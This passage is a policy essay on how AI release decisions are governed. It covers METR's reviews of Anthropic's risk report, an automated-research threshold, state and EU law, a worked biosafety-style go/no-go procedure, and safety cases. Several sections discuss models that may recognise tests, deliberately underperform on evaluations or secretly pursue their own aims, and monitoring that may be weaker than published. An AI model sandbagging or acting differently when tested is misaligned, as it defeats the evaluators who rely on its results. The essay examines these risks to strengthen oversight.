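In the August report, which was much longer at 186 pages, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) breaks this estimate into eight claims, including that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly and that severe hidden misalignment, of a kind that would show up across many situations, is very unlikely. It also lists reasons the claims might be wrong, including that models may recognise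 tests more often than the company believes.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's verdict on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

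How long the low risk estimate will hold depends on the reason for it. If the model is safe because it is not very capable, the argument weakens with every improvement, and Anthropic is trying to improve its models as fast as it can. Safeguards that work may keep the next model safe too.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it, but did neither. Its comments led to small changes in wording and some improvement in method, but Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions. They worked only from the company's internal report, without access to its systems.

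Later reviews had better terms. On 15 October, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk-assessment team. The company would have no veto over their published risk analysis. The change removed one of the October review's main weaknesses, but it was not a concession to that review, since Amodei had promised such access in September.

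### The threshold for automated AI research

In November METR and Anthropic disagreed about a threshold that Anthropic had already reworded twice that year. Under version 3.4, the threshold for automated research is met if the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, automated research is plausibly a substantial cause, and progress seems likely to accelerate further.

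Doubling the rate of progress is a demanding test. In the policy's example, more computing power and better algorithms together normally increase "effective" scale ninefold each year. Doubling that rate would fit two years of progress into one, an 81-fold (9 × 9) increase.

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR tried to measure this acceleration. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from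 AI.

The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when the team included other companies' models. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. The evidence supports the claim that progress had accelerated, but cannot establish whether the rate had passed 2.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below 2 and probably too high, but it added that it seemed "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In the policy's example, a factor of 1.97 would mean about 76-fold progress in a year, compared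 with 81-fold for a factor of 2, a difference nobody could measure reliably.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed what it called the company's "early warning threshold". METR and Anthropic had read the same numbers but differed over what a company should report when its best estimate is almost exactly at the threshold.

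Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The timing suggests that METR's work may have contributed, though the company did not say so. Companies can be liable for misleading investors, which gave Anthropic another reason to be candid.

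The words "observe or expect" made this decision possible. If the policy had required an observed doubling, Anthropic could have waited for better data while the acceleration continued. A threshold that includes forecasts suits a hazard that might develop faster than anybody can measure it. Its weakness is that forecasts are easy to adjust, and the company making the forecast is the one that has to act on it.

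Meeting the threshold had limited consequences. When a model is "highly capable", Anthropic must have a full outside review if it removes important information from the public risk report. It has also promised to keep logs of all critical development work and to attempt ambitious security research. But it has to stop only in the two situations that depend on competitors.

The public cannot check most of the evidence. Anthropic removed the majority of what METR found most informative, saying this would protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose the removal and freely publish its highest-level conclusions. The company's reason is legitimate, and similar to the case for withholding the H5N1 methods, but outsiders have to take the verdict on trust, as they did after NSABB's classified briefing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating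 Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that a naive extrapolation would put AI systems that fully improve themselves less than a year away, but readers can't tell how well the hidden evidence supports that.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and close social ties to the industry, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges compares this with financial auditing, where such ties could disqualify an auditor.

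Gyges wrote in September, before METR had publicly contradicted Anthropic on the threshold. The November reviews are good evidence that METR is willing to disagree. But the objection about authority still applies, because Anthropic could end the arrangement after a review it disliked.

Even a stronger reviewer would lack an agreed method. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" because companies do not make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. For instance, a model may score well on a test of its intentions only because training taught it to do well on such tests. If reviewers have to rely on judgement, Cotra would prefer that more people see the evidence.

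### Objecting from inside the company

Employees see more than any outsider, and they can object before a release. Under Anthropic's policy, staff experts draft the risk report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer read the criticism before deciding whether to approve the report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive both the report and the criticism, but normally only after the two executives have approved the report.

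At least 200 employees must receive the complete report. If each independently had a 2% chance of noticing and raising a serious flaw, the chance that at least one would do so would be 98%, compared with 33% for 20 readers. Until July 2026, the complete report had to go to all staff with ordinary clearance. Most of them now get a redacted version, which protects secrets but leaves fewer people who could spot a misleading omission.

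Staff can also report suspected breaches of the policy, anonymously if they wish, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not work under that officer. If the report is about the officer, it must go to at least one board member. The company promises to investigate, to protect the person who reported from retaliation and to update the board every quarter. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly.

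This channel covers only breaches, so an employee who thinks a model is too dangerous but accepts that everybody followed the procedure has nothing to report. The yearly outside compliance check has the same limit, since it examines whether the company followed its procedures and not whether its decisions were sound.

The trust has somewhat more power. Since April 2026 it has been able to demand an outside review of a risk report, and it must approve the reviewer. It cannot veto an ordinary release, but it helps choose the company's directors, so executives have a reason to take its objections seriously.

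At OpenAI, the internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and company leaders can accept or reject its advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release until the company has dealt with the committee's concerns. This is the clearest power to stop a launch against management's wishes in the three companies' published arrangements. Google DeepMind gives the decision to councils of company employees.

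These bodies help only if somebody tells them about a problem in time, which usually didn't happen in the biosafety disputes. An employee with a right to go straight to the board committee would be better able to warn them in time than one who had to persuade a manager first.

### What governments can demand

The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test some models before release under voluntary agreements. In 2025 the American centre found two security flaws in ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. A tester who only suspects that a model is hiding an ability has much less influence than one who can show the company a flaw, because the company can reply that nobody has demonstrated the ability.

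California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes part of the voluntary system compulsory. In the text that METR quotes, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework covering how it sets and assesses thresholds. It must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who assess these risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the authorities. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

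The law mostly holds companies to promises they write themselves. Calvin complained that Anthropic had written a separate, weaker framework for legal compliance, with no binding provisions on models it uses only internally. If so, the company can promise more in its voluntary policy than in the document the state can enforce. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of yearly revenue for any company large enough to face the full requirements. The attorney general can sue over a broken promise or a false statement, but the law gives no official the power to approve or refuse a release.

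New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it to remove this ban and bring it closer to California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new state office will oversee them. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

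The deleted ban would have given courts a vague standard for judging a model's release. A prosecutor would have had to show that a risk was unreasonable even if the harm had never occurred, with the same problems of evidence that made the H5N1 calculations so uncertain. The remaining law is easier to enforce because a court can establish whether a company filed a report, but it is less useful to anyone who thinks the company reported everything and released a dangerous model anyway.

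Congress could override both laws. Mowshowitz describes a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would have replaced significant parts of state law with federal rules. Calvin objected that the draft set an enormously high bar for the federal government to block a dangerous model. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the matter better.

The European Union has the strongest powers of the three. Its code of practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed, describes how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. They must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, and proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable. The developer still makes that judgement, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order an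 evaluation of a model, and restrict, withdraw or recall it.

European law also lets outsiders raise concerns with the regulator. A panel of independent scientists can send the Commission's AI Office a formal alert if the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, and businesses that build on a model can complain that its developer has broken the rules. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk before a disaster happens, but only if its evaluation gives rise to "serious and substantiated concern". For an undemonstrated hazard, this requirement puts the burden of proof back on the objector, usually after the model has gone on sale.

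## Applying the biosafety rules to a go/no-go decision

Suppose an AI developer wants to sell online access to a newly finished model and also publish its weights, the numbers that would let anybody run it on their own computers. The fear is that the model could help a criminal shut down a power company. Testers ask the model 300 times to take control of a simulated company network, and it fails every time. The developer's policy allows release only if the success rate is below 0.1%, but 300 failures rule out only rates above about 1%.

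The evaluators want to hold the release because the true rate could be almost ten times the limit. The development team replies that nobody has shown any hazard. Both are right about the facts. A model with a success rate of 0.5%, five times the limit, would have no successes in 300 attempts 22% of the time. The policy sets a limit but doesn't assign the burden of proof, so the answer depends on which of the four model rules the company follows.

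### Four rules and one clean test

The model goes on sale if the evaluators must show that it is dangerous, because they have no successes to point to. If the developers must instead show that it is safe, the release waits, because their evidence supports a limit of 1% and they need 0.1%.

If reviewers weigh risks against benefits, their decision depends on what they believed before the test. Suppose the company set its limit at the break-even point, and the expected harm rises in proportion to the success rate. The reviewers initially think the true rate is equally likely to be 0.5% or 0.02%. After 300 failures, they should give the higher rate a probability of 19%. That makes the average 0.11%, just over the limit, so they hold the model. If they had started with a 40% probability for the higher rate, the average would be 0.085% and they would release it.

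The remaining rule treats the model as hazardous until somebody shows otherwise. The company may release it only with strict safeguards, as three developers did in 2025 when they couldn't rule out that their models would help with weapons. Without working safeguards, the company has to delay the release.

More testing would change the answer under every rule except the first. The developers need about 3,000 clean attempts in total, which is practical if software can run and score them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an industry report, estimates that mostly automated comparisons take days, and that closer tests of a model near a threshold take a few days to a couple of weeks. Realistic simulations with human participants cost too much to repeat for every model, so 3,000 of them would be impractical.

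A longer test also gives a safe model more chances to fail, so the developers could agree beforehand to allow a few successful attempts. If the true success rate is 0.02%, allowing up to two successes in about 6,300 attempts, instead of none in 3,000, would raise the model's chance of passing from 55% to 87%.

It may be easier to prove that a safeguard works. Suppose the company adds a filter that blocks requests for such attacks, and applies its limit to the model and filter together. If the filter blocks at least 90% of these requests, the 1% bound falls to 0.1%. Testers need only 29 attempts, all blocked, to show at the usual standard that the filter misses fewer than 10%. But those attempts must be as inventive as a real attacker's. The two rates also can't simply be multiplied if the requests that get through are the ones the model handles best.

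| Rule | 300 clean attempts | 3,000 clean attempts | 300 clean attempts and a filter shown to stop 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators must show danger | Release | Release | Release |
| Developers must show safety | Hold | Release | Release with the filter |
| Balance of risks and benefits | Hold, narrowly | Release | Release with the filter |
| Treat as hazardous until shown otherwise | Release only with safeguards | Release without special safeguards | Release with the filter |

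A staged release reduces the number of dangerous attempts but doesn't lower their success rate. At a 1% success rate, a full release that attracted 10,000 malicious attempts a year would lead to 100 successes a year, while a release to vetted customers that attracted ten would lead to one every ten years. The Forum reports that some developers continue detailed testing during a limited release, but it cautions that being able to change or withdraw a model helps much less with sudden, severe harm than with dangers that grow gradually. A month without incidents among vetted customers is also little evidence of what criminals would do. The company should therefore decide in advance what evidence would justify the next stage.

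### Running the dispute through a procedure

The biological disputes suggest a procedure with six parts. Suppose the developer had adopted it before testing began.

The first part is a written plan that places the burden of proof on the developers, who must show with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 0.1% for the model as users will receive it. The plan also defines what counts as a success and sets the number of attempts. The dispute over EcoHealth's growth limit strongly supports specifying the measurement beforehand, because NIH and EcoHealth later disagreed about what the laboratory should have measured and when. Precedents from biology give weaker support for placing the burden on the developers. NSABB's presumption in favour of publishing the H5N1 papers shows that the burden of proof can affect a close vote, but it does not show who should bear it.

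*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar plan, in which outside evaluators record their question, methods and the evidence they need before they start. They could change these later, but would have to document and justify any change. This addresses a concern of the Frontier Model Forum, which notes that testers often discover flaws in an experiment only while running it.

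The second part is a default with a time limit. Since 300 attempts do not meet the burden, the model goes on hold for 21 days. The 2014 funding pause is strong evidence that a hold needs an end date, because officials expected it to last less than a year and it lasted 38 months. Executive Order 14292 shows that a date alone is not enough. It gave officials 120 days to replace the existing policy (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*), but they took more than 14 months. Meanwhile, the Congressional Research Service (2025) found it unclear which rules covered some of the research.

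A missed deadline therefore needs an automatic consequence, although none of the biological cases tested one. In the example, a case still undecided after 21 days goes to a second panel, which has seven days. If that panel is also late, the company may offer the model only to vetted customers, with the filter in place, because automatic full release would reward developers for stalling.

The third part is mandatory referral. The test produced an upper bound above the limit, so the testing software sends the results to an outside panel the same day, and no manager decides whether the case is serious enough to refer. Experience in biology strongly supports taking this decision away from interested parties. The P3CO panel received four projects in more than seven years, and NIH staff settled a question about EcoHealth's viruses without asking the agency responsible. The evidence that a mandatory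 rule would work better is only moderate. In the Wisconsin Ebola case, a rule already required NIH's approval for lower containment, but work began before NIH corrected the local committee.

The fourth part is a hearing on new evidence. In the third week the developers return with one success in 3,000 attempts, which gives an upper bound of 0.16% on the success rate. Outside attackers they hired also tried 60 times to get past the filter and failed each time. That supports a miss rate below 5%, and a combined success rate below about 0.008%.

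The panel votes twice, finding that the model alone has not met the limit but that the model behind the filter has. NSABB's second review gives moderate support for such a hearing. Questioning the authors in person helped, but the board never voted separately on the danger and on the best option, and its expert witnesses had a stake in the answer. To remedy this, *Safety Cases* proposes that independent experts prepare a "risk case" against the system and argue it alongside the developer's case over several rounds. In the example, the evaluators use their risk case to warn that the filter may stop working by next month because attackers will share any successful trick.

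The fifth part is a refusal that managers cannot override. The panel approves online access behind the filter but refuses publication of the weights, because anyone with the weights could run the model without the filter. The chief executive may add restrictions or cancel the launch, but may not publish the weights. This copies the rule that protects university biosafety committees and the boards that review research on people. AI companies usually let executives make the final decision. The rule's long use shows that institutions can work under it, but hardly anyone publishes refusals, so there is little evidence that it leads to better decisions. Overall, the support for this part is moderate.

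Finally, either side may appeal to a different panel, which has seven days to rule. The developers argue that one success in 3,000 was bad luck. The appeal panel upholds the refusal but will reconsider if a new run of 6,300 attempts produces no more than two successes. It will count every run, so that the developers cannot repeat the test until they get a lucky result. The evaluators argue that 60 attacks on the filter were too few. The panel lets the approval stand for 90 days, provided that outsiders attack the filter every month and the company cuts off access if the miss rate rises above 5%.

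So the company releases the model with safeguards and keeps its weights private. The two-sided appeal, the last part of the procedure, has the weakest support from biosafety practice, because none of the appeals described earlier gave objectors the same rights as researchers. The lawsuit over frost-protecting bacteria forced a closer review, but it took years, as did the Dutch licence case. The best argument for a two-sided appeal is that if only researchers can appeal, a new panel can correct mistaken refusals but not mistaken approvals.

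### Testing the analogy

These rules will work for AI only if a model's release resembles a biological experiment in the relevant ways.

One premise is that reviewers are independent enough to say no. University committees also fall short of this, but NIH can overrule a lenient one. An AI developer often pays its outside evaluators and employs the internal ones. If it could choose among five evaluators, each with an independent 20% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model, there would be a 67% chance that at least one would pass it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes limiting developers' influence through standard contracts that prevent them from shopping for a favourable auditor, disclosure of financial ties, and a waiting period before people move between auditing and industry. Kalkar and colleagues want a separate fund to pay evaluators. They also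 worry about social ties and shared beliefs, which are harder to remove. The difference from biosafety review is serious, but changes to evaluators' funding and contracts can correct much of it.

A second premise is that somebody can enforce a refusal. In American biology, institutions obey review committees because of the sanctions behind them, mainly the loss of federal funding. AI developers mostly raise private money, so copying the committees would not give a panel the same power over them. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that many earlier research rules bound only government grantees and left much of the private sector to voluntary commitments. AI companies are therefore most like privately funded laboratories, which the rules reached least. The panel in the example has power only because the company agreed to it, and the company could withdraw next year.

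Whether a mistake is reversible depends on the form of release. Publishing weights is like printing the H5N1 methods, and Osterholm's argument for withholding those methods applies here too, because the company can publish later but can never take the weights back. Online access is more like an experiment that a biosafety officer can stop. If malicious attempts were spread evenly over two years, cutting off access after one month would prevent 23 of every 24. But somebody has to notice the problem, and as *Safety Cases* observes, a developer can withdraw a model only if its weights are secure. The same test result can therefore justify online access but be too weak to justify publishing the weights.

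The difference in speed is a smaller obstacle than it looks. The new US biology panel aims to take 90 days, while AI companies decide in weeks. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield et al., 2026) describes how six reviewers spent about a day a week for three months examining Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. They completed only one round of review and had little contact with the company. If the six had worked full time and divided the work perfectly, they would have needed about 13 working days. A 21-day review is therefore possible, but tight. Reviewers could start on the argument while the company is still training the model, and leave only the final test results for the end.

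A rival may release a similar model even if the company holds its own back. Biologists faced the same problem, since other laboratories could have repeated the H5N1 experiments. This possibility matters when the panel decides how to respond to a danger, but not when it judges whether the danger exists. Suppose releasing the model adds 1 in 1,000 to the chance of a major attack, and there is a 30% probability that a rival's release would add the same amount regardless. Holding the model back would still lower the expected chance of an attack by 0.7 in 1,000. If a rival's equivalent model is already on sale, the benefit of a hold may be close to zero, but the company should have to show that the two models are equivalent.

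The analogy is weakest on the test itself, because a model might recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, which a virus cannot do. Barrett and colleagues could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Pro had deliberately underperformed. They judged its results moderate evidence that it lacked expert-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked such stealth in real use. In the invented case, even a 2% chance that the model is hiding a 10% success rate would add 0.2 percentage points to the expected rate, twice the limit.

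This affects all four rules, since each relies on the test results. Before accepting clean results, however many there are, the panel should ask for evidence that the testers' methods can bring out a hidden ability. It can also put more weight on the filter. If the filter is separate software, outsiders can attack it directly, and the results don't depend on whether the model shows its full ability.

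### Safety cases, outside verifiers and licences

Several proposals would give AI developers something closer to biology's formal reviews. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, favour safety cases, which are structured arguments for release. The developer states a safety objective and the conditions under which the argument holds, and reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them. For example, the objective might be to keep the yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below 1 in 10 million. An internal team could review the argument before managers decide, or a licence could depend on a regulator approving it, as in the nuclear industry.

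In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) would require more of developers, who would have to list the assumptions behind their tests and justify each one to outside experts. In the invented case, the developers would have to show that the evaluators had considered every important way to attack a power company, that a model which fails in the simulated network would also fail against a real one, and that the testers had drawn out the model's full ability. If the developers could not show this, Barnett and Thiergart say development should stop. They believe that nobody can currently justify many of these assumptions, so their rule would stop much of today's most advanced work. It would also give developers a strong reason to pay for the research needed to justify them.

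Critics' main objection is that safety cases miss unknown risks and may create false confidence. This concern comes from experience in other industries. Charles Haddon-Cave's review of the crash of a British Nimrod military aircraft, cited in *Safety Cases*, proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases" so that reviewers would concentrate on what could fail. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) uses the term "paper safety" for cases that rubber-stamp a decision. It also discusses the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's view that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead, and replies that a proper safety case requires collecting evidence about risks throughout development.

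The DeepMind review partly supports both sides. DeepMind had argued that a misaligned model would need expert-level stealth to cause severe harm. Barrett and colleagues countered by citing the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, in which a faulty software update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers although nobody had hidden anything. The safety case had missed a way severe harm could occur, as the critics would expect. But outsiders could find the gap because DeepMind had published its reasoning step by step. It was unclear whether the company had used the document to decide on a release or written it only as research.

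A safety margin can cover some of what developers do not know. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the EU's code of practice requires a margin for weak testing, later improvements to a model and safeguards that fail. A threefold margin would lower the example company's limit to about 0.033%, and the developers would need about 9,000 clean attempts. But if criminals could cause a blackout by a route that the simulated network does not include, even a million clean attempts would not reveal it. A safety case is therefore more useful as an argument for outsiders to challenge than as a certificate. Few outsiders can do so, and Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, note that developers do not currently make such cases available even to the customers who build on their models.

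Regular auditing would give some outsiders that access. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. They recommend that all frontier developers meet the first, which matches the best current practice, and that the most advanced developers soon meet the second. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth. Companies could correct factual errors in a report but not influence its conclusions. Those conclusions would lapse when the assumptions behind them stopped being true.

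Kalkar and colleagues come closest to proposing an appeal. If a company refused to hand over information, an arbitrator would make a binding decision. If it disputed a finding, evaluators who had no part in the original assessment would review the finding. "Insufficient evidence" would be a valid verdict, so a company could not gain by withholding data. That verdict is also the most accurate one for the 300 attempts. However, the proposal does not give the people a model might endanger a similar right to dispute findings.

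Legislators have begun to adopt parts of these ideas. Kalkar and colleagues report that, from 2028, Illinois will require large developers to undergo yearly independent audits for catastrophic risk. A California law passed in September 2026 lets the state recognise qualified verifiers but does not require developers to use them. A bill introduced in Congress in July would require assessments every six months by verifiers licensed by the Department of Commerce. Kalkar and colleagues do not describe any of these measures as giving a verifier the power to refuse a release. Fixed intervals are also poorly suited to release decisions, because a company that releases a model every two months would release most of its models between yearly audits.

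A licence for each major release would fill both gaps. The company could not sell the model until a regulator had approved it, which would replace the sanction that NIH funding provides in biology. However, Buhl and colleagues warn that reviewing safety cases takes a regulator a lot of work, and that subjective judgements leave room for favours to industry. A regulator can overlook an unknown danger as easily as a company can, so a licence should expire, as the 90-day approval does in the example. *Safety Cases* proposes that auditors keep checking the argument after release and revoke approval as soon as new evidence undermines it. The regulator in the example could then order the company to cut off access to the model the same day, but this would not recall the weights if the company had already published them.
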